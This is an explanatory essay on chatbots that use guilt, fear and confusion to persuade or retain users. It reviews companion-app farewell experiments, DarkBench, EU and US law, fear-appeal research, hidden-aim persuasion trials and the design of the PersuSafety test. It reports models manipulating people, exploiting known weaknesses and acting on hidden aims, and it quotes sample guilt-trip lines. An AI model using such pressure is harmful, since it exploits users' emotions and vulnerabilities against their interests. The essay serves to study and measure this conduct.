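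It didn't for any of the tactics, and neither did enjoyment, so people weren't staying because they liked it. Anger explained part of the effect of all five manipulative replies on the number of messages and words, but not on time, which suggests short, cross answers. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply on all three measures. It worked in the opposite direction for the "I need you" reply, and the researchers suspect that neediness put people off.

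The guilt result may not apply to longer relationships. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the researchers had expected little guilt for that reason. A user who has confided in the same companion every night for a year has much more to feel guilty about. Mediation analysis is also weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomly assigned Jessie's replies but couldn't assign participants' feelings. They also asked about those feelings only after the extra chatting, so some participants may have become angry during the argument that followed Jessie's reply.

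The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative farewell. Three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, 30% out of curiosity and 15% with annoyance or discomfort (a conversation could fit more than one description). More than half of those who received the plea not to leave answered politely. One person reassured Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Another, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

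The researchers didn't measure politeness, so the mediation analysis couldn't pick it up. It seems a likely reason for many of the replies. People who answer a clingy chatbot courteously may not feel guilty. They may be following the usual rule that you don't walk off while somebody is talking. An agent that exploits this habit keeps people talking when they intended to leave, without causing much distress.

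A third experiment, with 1,160 people, used only the "one more thing" reply and found that it worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute chats. Curiosity was again higher than after an ordinary goodbye, at about 68 points out of 100 compared with 51, while enjoyment was the same. This kind of hook doesn't need an existing relationship, although comparing 5 minutes with 15 gives little evidence of how it would work after a year of chats.

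The most effective tactic in the study was called "fear of missing out", but it seems to have worked through curiosity, which is not a form of distress. It may still be manipulative, since Jessie had nothing in particular to say, but it isn't affective exploitation. The plea "I need you" is a much better example of affective exploitation, and it added about 26 seconds and less than one message per person.

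### What it costs the company

Participants in the experiment with the fictional app were also asked whether they would criticise it to others and whether its maker deserved to be sued. The two most forceful replies drew the worst ratings on every question. After reading "No, you're not going", people rated their intention to quit at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after the neutral reply, and their intention to criticise the app at 67, compared with 35. The plea not to leave drew ratings that were nearly as bad. The "one more thing" reply did the company no measurable harm on any of the questions.

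De Freitas and colleagues conclude that subtle tactics can prolong use without detection, but their participants rated all five replies, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one. This suggests that people noticed the hook, at least when a researcher asked, but weren't bothered enough to leave. In a summary of the work for an August 2026 talk (HBS AI Institute, *The Prompt*, 2026), De Freitas adds that curiosity holds people less well when they suspect someone is trying to manipulate them. Recognising the hook may therefore offer some protection, even if people don't complain about it.

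The participants rated an imaginary app after reading two lines of conversation, and real users often keep apps that annoy them. But the pattern matches the earlier experiments on web design, in which consumers punished the aggressive version and mostly tolerated the mild one. If customers' anger is the only restraint on a company, it will discourage only the crudest pressure, and even then only if the company tracks the right figures. A company that measured only the two minutes after a goodbye would find that all five manipulative replies did better than a polite farewell.

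### A test for chatbots in general

Companion apps are a special case, because they sell affection. *DarkBench* is a set of test questions for language models of all kinds. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote examples by hand, had language models generate more, and ended up with 660 prompts in six categories:

- **Brand bias:** favouring the developer's own products.
- **User retention:** trying to create a sense of friendship, especially one that misrepresents what the chatbot is.
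- **Sycophancy:** being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's existing views.
- **Anthropomorphisation:** presenting itself as a person or as having feelings.
- **Harmful generation:** producing harmful material such as misinformation.
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarise or rephrase it.

The researchers put each prompt once to 14 models, which gave 9,240 replies, and had three judge models check each reply for the dark pattern being tested. On average, the judges found it in 48% of replies. Sneaking was the most frequent at 79%, followed by user retention at 77%, and sycophancy was the least frequent at 13%. The rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

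The researchers designed the prompts to bring the behaviour out, so those percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users meet it. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are no guide to current ones either. The comparisons between models are more informative. On user retention, Llama 3 70B scored 97% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41% on identical prompts, which suggests that developers have considerable influence over how readily a model offers friendship. Kran and colleagues go further and write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but a test of replies can't show that, because a model might have picked up the preference from its training data without anyone planning it.

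The judges had biases of their own. As a judge, Google's Gemini found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did. Comparing three judges from different companies lets researchers detect such bias, which they couldn't do with a single judge.

None of DarkBench's six categories covers guilt, shame or fear, and for emotional pressure that gap matters more than the scores. Kran and colleagues based their list mainly on what would benefit a company selling chatbot subscriptions, and they acknowledge that confirmshaming might be common in models built to push such subscriptions. A model could pass the whole test and still tell the tenant that a loving parent would have signed. The format also suits this kind of pressure poorly, because each test is one prompt and one reply, while an agent with a goal usually starts to push after someone has said no. Akbulut and colleagues come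 closer to covering emotional pressure, since the eight cues they looked for include appeals to guilt and fear.

### European law

Laws have taken two approaches, which roughly follow the distinction between outcome harm and process harm. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcome harm. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

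A second ban in the same article covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It too applies only where the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The harm threshold matters a great deal in the cases discussed so far. If the frightening message gets the tenant to sign a plan she can't afford, and she later loses her home, the harm is plainly significant. If Jessie's pleading delays somebody by half a minute, it isn't, although the same pleading every night for a year might do significant harm. De Freitas and colleagues write that the farewell tactics align with the AI Act's account of manipulation. That may be true of the techniques, but it leaves out significant harm, the condition that would be hardest to prove.

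Distress is also missing from the Act's list of vulnerabilities, so the tenant's panic would not be enough for a regulator to act against the 2 a.m. message. The regulator could instead point to her poverty, or argue that choosing the moment was itself a manipulative technique.

Rules on dark patterns in web design are less demanding about harm. A presentation by the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (2023) includes two of the definitions. The EU's Digital Services Act describes practices that materially distort or impair people's ability to make free and informed choices, "either purposefully or in effect". California's privacy law counts an interface as a dark pattern if it substantially impairs users' autonomy, regardless of what the business intended. Neither definition requires intent, so applying them doesn't depend on whether a program can have intentions. But the first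 law covers online platforms and the second covers personal data, so neither provides a general rule for persuasive chatbots.

### American law

Congress has done little to regulate AI, and the main federal consumer authority, the Federal Trade Commission, relies on its older power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its staff described dark patterns in a 2022 report, quoted by De Freitas and colleagues, as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy". A false deadline is a straightforward case of deception, and a chatbot's statement that it exists solely for the user may be another. An honest guilt trip is harder to act against because the commission would have to show that it was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

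The states have moved faster, and by September 2026 twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI system and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Ten also impose duties towards minors, which generally include taking reasonable measures against emotional manipulation.

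State laws on companion chatbots differ a good deal. Washington requires providers to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. One example, which IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes from a law firm's analysis, is asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Oregon's law requires operators to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with underage users, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. That would seem to cover a chatbot saying "I need you". California's first companion law requires warnings and reminders to take breaks, but it lacks the other two states' stronger limits on manipulative engagement, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). In September 2026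 California added a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

New York went furthest with a second law, signed on 28 October 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and use guilt to keep those users talking, much like what the farewell audit found. The law lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. They include emotional appeals by the chatbot, flattery, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and the use of anything personal that the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier, according to the bill text given in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features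 for Minors* (2026). Companies may not offer these features to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

The New York law is closer to a rule about process. It makes an emotional appeal to a fifteen-year-old unlawful even if it does no damage, so the attorney general need not prove significant harm. But the ban also covers harmless remarks, such as a chatbot telling a teenager that it would be sad if she gave up the piano. It may also miss the tactic that worked best, as in "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." That line expresses no emotion, and unless the attorney general's regulations extend the list, a company could argue that it is not an emotional appeal.

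New York's new law and most of the others would do little for the tenant. She is an adult, and the strictest duties concern minors. Tobey and colleagues found that every state except Hawaii made exceptions for chatbots that, like the landlord's agent, serve business purposes or other narrow functions. New York's new law exempts customer service bots that can't talk about anything else, so it would allow an agent that discusses only the rent to tell her that a good mother would sign tonight. Her case would depend on general consumer protection law, which eight states invoked in October 2026 when they sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

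## Does raising fear, guilt or confusion change what people believe and do?

Psychologists have studied *fear appeals* since the 1950s, mostly in campaigns about health and road safety. A fear appeal is a frightening message that describes a threat and recommends something people can do about it. The landlord's message does both, since it threatens the tenant with life on the street and offers her a plan to sign. Experiments in which chatbots apply the pressure are much more recent, and their results are less alarming than one might expect, at least for the average participant.

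### Fear and a way out

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against alarming messages. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they found that people may stop paying attention, turn against the messenger, or forget or play down the threat. A tenant who gets the frightening message might leave it unread, reply with an insult, or decide that landlords never really go to court.

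Many researchers now explain these reactions with the *extended parallel process model*, described in *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*. In this model, people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they are worried enough, they judge whether they can do what the message recommends and whether it would help. They act to reduce the danger if they think both are true, and otherwise reduce their fear instead, for example by deciding that they can text and drive safely. They may also respond with *reactance*, or resistance to being pushed, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes as another way of controlling fear without dealing with its cause.

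The model depends on what people *believe* they can do. Unlike the action recommended in an honest vaccination campaign, signing tonight only seems to reduce the danger. But signing is easy and would end the tenant's fear at once, so under the model the message could work on her even though she can't afford the plan. The blaming message may work similarly, by presenting her signature as proof that she is a good mother, but the model was built to explain fear, so applying it to guilt is a guess.

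Researchers disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute that has also divided institutions, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them ineffective. Experiments on dangerous driving have also given inconsistent results, which *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* attributes to differences in their design and in what they measured.

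Findings on fear appeals differ depending on whether researchers measure attitudes and intentions or behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes and their intention to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine after seeing flipcharts with or without a fear appeal. The review also cites a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes and intentions, so attitudes account for only about 41% of the variation in intentions, and people may still be prevented from acting on those intentions. However, *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which health messages based on the model did change behaviour.

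Even effects on intentions can be small. *When information security depends on font size* varied how prominent and threatening a computer security warning was in an experiment with nearly 1,500 people. Differences between the versions accounted for between 2% and 3% of the variation in both fear (Cohen's f = 0.16) and the intention to take precautions (f = 0.15).

People can also become more afraid without changing what they believe about the danger. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that pictures frightened smokers more than text did but didn't change how threatened they thought they were or how confident they were that they could do something about the threat. The finding is tentative because few of the experiments measured how likely smokers thought harm was. If it holds, a vivid message could alarm the tenant without giving her a better idea of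 her chances in court.

### A chatbot that never mentioned hope

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested whether a gloomy chatbot raises more money than a cheerful one. They recruited 360 people in the UK and the European Union who had given to charity before. Each participant chatted for three minutes with "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot collecting for a fictional wildlife charity, and then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

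Each of Alex's eight personalities was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic versions had instructions never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive. The experiment is therefore a much better test of pessimism than of authority.

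Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities. Overall, people gave slightly more to the pessimistic versions than to the optimistic ones, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The result was borderline (p = 0.05), meaning a difference this large would turn up about one time in twenty if pessimism had no effect. The researchers tested three traits, which raises the chance of at least one such fluke to roughly one in seven. Pessimism also accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. Genç and colleagues write that people gave "significantly more", which overstates their result.

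The pessimistic chatbots affected people's feelings much more clearly than their donations. Participants were in a worse mood afterwards, felt less in control, and rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and less competent. Differences between the eight personalities accounted for about 18% of the variation in mood, compared with 4% of the variation in donations. A charity that used the pessimistic version would reliably make people feel worse and might raise a little more money.

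Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve their bad mood, which psychologists call negative-state relief. They did not test this, and some of their results count against it. People in a better mood gave more, about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. Pessimism lowered mood by 1.85 points, so on that pattern alone it should have reduced donations by almost €1. Perhaps pessimism also raised donations in some other way that outweighed this reduction. Or perhaps mood had little influence on giving, and generous people enjoyed the conversation more. The money was also virtual, so nobody had to give up anything of their own to feel better.

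### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran a far larger test, with 10,101 people in nine experiments. The experiments covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on whether the police should use live facial recognition. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim of persuading them to take one side.

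In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the hidden aim and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser or stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements and could ask for advice or give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants didn't know this until the end.

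The table shows the percentage of people who changed their beliefs or acted in the direction the cards or the model favoured. "Switched sides" covers people who began on the opposite side. "Hardened" covers people who were neutral or already agreed and moved at least half the remaining distance towards the extreme.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden aim only | Told to manipulate | Significant difference between the two chatbots? |
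|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: hardened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: hardened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
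| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: hardened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

In policy and finance, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did. Unlike the cards, a chatbot can answer questions, so this doesn't show that manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in the finance experiments, talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details.

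The comparison between the two chatbots is more informative, especially in the policy experiments. A judge model counted manipulative tactics only in those experiments, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only on policy. It found such tactics in 30.3% of responses from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the chatbot given only the hidden aim. Even so, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups.

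The extra tactics may still have had an effect. A rough calculation from the study's counts suggests that they could have persuaded up to nine or ten more people in every hundred to switch sides without the experiment reliably detecting it. The experiment also compared a lot of manipulation with a little, because the chatbot with only a hidden aim sometimes used manipulative tactics too. If 8.8% of its responses contained a tactic and these were scattered at random, more than a third of five-response conversations would include at least one.

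The instructions to manipulate did make a significant difference to three outcomes, two of them in health. But the health chatbot that had only a hidden aim was unusually dull. Participants rated it 2.8 on a five-point scale for how knowledgeable it was, compared with 4.3 for the equivalent policy chatbot, and many found it repetitive. The health chatbot instructed to manipulate scored 3.3. It may have persuaded more people because it was less dull. Nobody counted how often either health chatbot used fear or guilt.

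### Why fear appeals went with less change

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular tactics went with particular outcomes. In conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were *less* likely to change their beliefs or act as the model wanted. People were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned some group of people or cast doubt on what others, such as the news media, had told them. (The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.)

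The model may have turned to fear and guilt only after its other arguments had failed, so a lower success rate with these tactics doesn't show that they put people off. Suppose 100 people talk to the model, half of them open-minded and half stubborn. Without any pressure, 60% of the open-minded people and 20% of the stubborn ones would change their minds. Suppose also that a fear appeal raises everyone's chance by 10 percentage points, and the model uses it on 10 of the open-minded people and 40 of the stubborn ones. Of the 50 people who receive the fear appeal, 19 (38%) change their minds, compared with 26 (52%) of the other 50. The first group has the lower rate because it contains more stubborn people, even though the appeal made everyone in it more likely to change their mind.

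Differences between topics could also produce these correlations. A model discussing facial recognition can easily find things to frighten people with, while one discussing farm subsidies can blame corrupt middlemen. If people hold firmer views on facial recognition than on subsidies, fear will be correlated with less change and blame with more, even if neither tactic has any effect. Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. Eight tactics and four outcomes allow up to 32 tests, of which one or two would look significant by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this.

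To test whether fear persuades people, researchers would have to have the model frighten a random subset of them while giving everyone the same facts. The experiment with the companion chatbot Jessie assigned replies at random, but it measured how long people stayed, not what they came to believe.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a message as a fear appeal only if it exaggerated a danger or made one up, so their results apply to the landlord's frightening message but not to honest warnings such as the plain one.

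### A hidden aim with and without a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 233 people. Each participant considered three imaginary situations and rated four options in each, one good and three harmful. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend, where the harmful options included blaming oneself. Participants then talked to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

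One agent was neutral and tried to help. A second had a hidden aim and was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and scoring, and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time with the second agent and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. The figures for purchases are less certain because one version of the paper gives 62.3% for the second agent and 35.8% for the neutral one in its abstract, but 61.4% and 28.3% in its results section. The abstract of a December 2025 revision reports odds ratios instead. On either set of percentages, the hidden aim made a difference of at least 26 points, and the list of tactics did not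 increase it.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to do harm. This is true of their agents, but the agent that had a hidden aim and no list of strategies was also instructed to work out the person's beliefs and emotions, and to consider the weaknesses that went with their personality, before choosing a strategy. The trial therefore compared an agent that had to find its own ways to manipulate people with one that was given a list of them.

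The trial also provides little evidence about distress, because the third agent rarely used it. When free to choose, the agent most often used *pleasure induction*, which means trying to make people feel good. This made up 30% of its responses about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems, while guilt trips made up only 2% and 5%. The list may even have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. In the purchase situations, 29% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive in the third agent, compared with 13% for the second and none for the neutral one.

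Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, looked at the same question in conversations closer to everyday use. They asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to choose a practical question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discuss it with GPT-4o. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or benign. The researchers then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. But the researchers measured the size of each change regardless of its direction, so their results can't show whether pressure persuaded some people and repelled others.

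### Belief, compliance and time

Distress may change what people do more than what they believe. The tenant can sign tonight while still believing, correctly, that she can't afford the plan. Akbulut and colleagues found that belief and action don't always change together. In their policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to sign, ask for advice or give up money, although fewer of them had come to hold their views more strongly. A test that measures only opinions could miss people who gave in without changing their minds.

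There is little evidence, though, that distress makes the average person much more likely to comply. The policy chatbot that used more than three times as many tactics raised no more money, and pessimism added very little to wildlife donations. But participants in these experiments could refuse without consequences. None of them risked trouble with a landlord, a court date or a child having to change schools, and it would be unethical to threaten volunteers with such things. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the pressure a charity might use than about debt collection.

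The evidence is clearer that pressure affects how long people stay. Jessie's pressure delayed people who had said goodbye, though the needy plea added little time. Luguri and Strahilevitz's results for trick questions and hidden information give better support for confusion as a way of getting people to agree. People who misunderstand a choice don't have to overcome any reluctance, and they don't feel pressure that they could resent.

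The effect also depends on the person. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful choices about purchases, but they tested many other characteristics too, so this finding needs confirming. They also excluded anyone with a mental or physical illness, for good ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues did not study tactics tailored to vulnerable people. The debt-collection simulations included "helpless" debtors, but language models played them.

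An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose one tenant in ten is already panicking, and the frightening message makes them 30 percentage points more likely to sign. The other nine find it offensive and become 3 points less likely to sign. Overall, the signing rate rises by 0.3 points, which even an experiment with 10,000 people would probably miss. The researchers would report that fear made no difference, even though the message led three in ten panicking tenants to sign when they would otherwise have refused or waited.

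## How is emotional pressure detected, and how often do models use it?

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so few developers could repeat them for every new model. Most tests of emotional pressure use language models as the persuader, the simulated user and the judge. These tests measure how likely a model is to use such pressure, but can't show whether a real person would have given in.

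### Building a test

Suppose a developer wants to find out whether the landlord's agent would exploit the tenant's worries about her children. The test could go like this:

1. Write a goal for the agent, such as getting the tenant to accept the $200 plan. The goal should be legitimate, because with a harmful one it would be hard to tell whether the pressure came from the agent or from the task.
2. Describe the tenant for the model that will play her, including her income, her debt and a weakness. In this case, she dreads being thought a bad mother.
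3. Write down the true facts, including the court hearing, so that the judge model can recognise a lie.
4. Let the two models talk. The tenant can refuse, and the agent can ask again until they reach a limit on the number of messages.
5. Have the judge model score the conversation for each tactic on a list.
6. Run the test again with the same goal, facts and tenant, but tell the agent about her weakness.

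The tenant has the same weakness in both versions of the conversation, but the agent knows about it in only one. If the agent uses more guilt in that version, the knowledge is the likely cause. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so the developer needs many pairs of conversations, with many different tenants.

The comparison can miss some exploitation. Even when the agent hasn't been briefed, the tenant may say, "I feel I've let my children down." An agent that exploits this will use guilt in both versions, and the scores won't differ. The comparison can also suggest exploitation where there is none, since an agent that knows anything personal about someone may write more emotionally. A third version, in which the agent learns something personal but harmless, such as that she grows tomatoes, would help check for this.

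### What PersuSafety found

Liu and colleagues built a large test of this kind, called PersuSafety, with 472 harmful tasks and 100 ethically neutral ones. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the tasks, and people removed the implausible ones. The harmful tasks concern relationships, marketing, careers, money, digital privacy and health. In one, the persuader has to sell a retirement plan by overstating its returns.

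GPT-4o played the person, usually as one of five characters. Four had a weakness (emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible or anxious), and the fifth was resilient. Conversations ran for up to 15 turns and could continue after a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, scored each of the 15 tactics from 0 to 2.

The study tested eight models as persuaders. All date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how current models behave. The study is now more useful as an example of how to run such a test and what can go wrong.

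Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, accepted most of them. But Claude used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it did accept. Liu and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses harmful tasks doesn't predict how it will behave in the ones it accepts.

Each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted, so Claude's comes from a smaller and different set of tasks than Mistral's. The neutral tasks allow a fairer comparison, and the pattern seems to hold there too. With the weakness hidden, Claude scored 1.29 for manipulative emotional appeals and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.47. Perhaps Anthropic trained Claude to recognise harmful requests but paid less attention to how it carried out acceptable ones. Or Claude, as the more capable model, may have been better at playing the assigned role.

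Both models used more pressure on neutral tasks when they knew about the weakness:

| Model | Tactic | Weakness hidden | Weakness visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Manipulative emotional appeals | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Guilt-tripping | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Manipulative emotional appeals | 0.47 | 1.07 |

These averages are hard to interpret because a score of 1 means that the judge wasn't sure. An average of 1.28 could mean that 64% of conversations contained clear guilt-tripping and the rest none, or that 28% were clear and the rest ambiguous. Similarly, an average of 0.70 could mean anything from no clear cases to 35%. Guilt-tripping very probably did increase, but we can't tell from the averages how many of the simulated people were guilt-tripped in an observer's judgment.

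The persuaders also adapted to the character they were addressing. On harmful tasks where the character's weakness was visible, GPT-4o's average score for manipulative emotional appeals was 1.80 with the emotionally sensitive character and 1.12 with the resilient one.

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o time limits or penalties for failing in some neutral tasks, pressure similar to that on an agent with a sales target. Its average score across the tactics rose from 0.24 to 0.29. The score rose most with the conflict-averse character, from 0.22 to 0.32. It did not rise with the anxious one, so the researchers overstate the result when they write that pressure "consistently" led to worse behaviour. Telling the model how much the persuader stood to gain barely changed the average (0.25).

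### An instruction to use the weakness

The comparison between hidden and visible weaknesses has a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues' printed instructions give the persuader a list of strategies it can use, and the paper defines only the 15 unethical ones. The instructions then describe the person's character and tell the model to "carefully utilize this information to select your persuasion strategies" based on the person's weaknesses.

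The rise in Claude's guilt-tripping score from 0.70 to 1.28 therefore shows how Claude responded when told to exploit a weakness, an instruction a dishonest landlord could also give. It doesn't show that Claude would exploit a weakness it had only learned about, for example from a note in the tenant's file. To test that, the developer would have to mention the weakness without telling the agent how to persuade the tenant. A stricter test would also tell the agent to treat the tenant fairly, then check whether it did.

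The instructions matter just as much for interpreting low scores. A model that seldom uses manipulative tactics has passed a harder test if its instructions listed them.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the rates

Human checkers found the PersuSafety judge 92.6% accurate, but accuracy can be misleading when a tactic is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages contain a guilt appeal, and a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 messages with guilt appeals and 49 without. It labels 949 messages correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%, but it reports a rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%.

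The same judge would also understate the differences between models. If a second model used guilt in 10% of its messages, the judge would report 13.5%. That model would be using guilt five times as often as the first, but its reported rate would be only twice as high.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

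In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the right answer. A single accuracy figure isn't enough for this calculation.

Liu and colleagues told their judge to be strict and to "avoid any false negatives", which probably produced more false alarms. That is reasonable for a safety check, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm, but it makes the scores less suitable as estimates of frequency. They also gave the judge the persuader's role and the true facts of each case. A judge told that a salesman is dishonest may rate an ordinary question such as "How are your kids?" as manipulative.

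The human check was also fairly lenient. Two people reviewed each judgment that was checked, but they started from the judge's score and corrected it if they disagreed. People who see an answer first tend to accept it in borderline cases. A stricter check would have them label the conversations without seeing the judge's scores, then compare the two.

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to this for their study of Gemini 3 Pro. They collected 5,401 labels from crowdworkers on 499 of a model's responses from 271 conversations, added labels from experts and their own team, and measured their judge model against them all. If the crowdworkers had considered all eight tactics for every response, they would have averaged fewer than 1.4 labels per decision, so many decisions may have rested on one or two people's opinions.

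A judge may also favour models from its own family. DarkBench (Kran and colleagues) found that a Gemini judge was more lenient than other judges towards Gemini models. In PersuSafety, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the judge and one of the persuaders, so a similar bias would affect the comparison between Claude and Llama. It would matter less when comparing Claude's results with and without knowledge of the weakness, because the same judge scored both in the same way.

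### What counts as a guilt appeal?

A judge model can only be as reliable as the human labels used to check it, and people disagree about guilt. Consider three things the landlord's agent could tell the tenant:

- "An eviction might mean your children have to change schools."
- "I'm sure you want to do right by your children."
- "A parent who cared about them would have signed by now."

Almost anyone would call the last one a guilt appeal. The first is a relevant fact, though it might make her feel just as guilty. The second could be kindness or a veiled reproach, depending on what came before it. Liu and colleagues' definition of guilt-tripping, strictly applied, depends on whether the person feels guilty, which a judge has to guess from the transcript. It would also cover the remark about schools if that made the tenant feel guilty about refusing.

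Two people can agree on most messages and still disagree about which ones contain emotional pressure. Suppose they read the same 100 messages and each flag ten as guilt appeals, but only five messages are flagged by both. They agree on 90 messages, but 85 of those are messages neither flagged. Of the 15 that at least one person flagged, they agree on only five. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, would be 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected if both guessed at the same rates.

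The categories also overlap. In PersuSafety, "manipulative emotional appeals" include playing on someone's guilt, but "guilt-tripping" is also a separate tactic, and "playing on identity" covers manipulating a person's sense of who they are. The remark about a parent who cared could count under all three. The increases in Claude's scores for emotional appeals and for guilt-tripping may therefore come partly from the same sentences. A model that favours guilt will also get a higher average over all 15 tactics than one that favours a tactic listed only once.

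The definition must also specify whether one case is a single response or a whole conversation. Akbulut and colleagues counted responses, while Liu and colleagues scored whole conversations. For example, Gemini 3 Pro used a tactic in 8.8% of its responses when given only a hidden aim, which could mean that more than a third of its conversations contained one.

### Real and simulated people

Akbulut and colleagues don't report which differences between simulated and real people led the model to use more manipulative tactics with the simulated ones, but there are some likely candidates. A real person may type only "no thanks", while a model playing an emotionally sensitive character tends to explain its feelings in full sentences, which the persuader can then use. The simulated person also never gets bored or has to leave. If pressure tends to start after the honest arguments have run out,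 a person who stays for 15 turns will see more of it.

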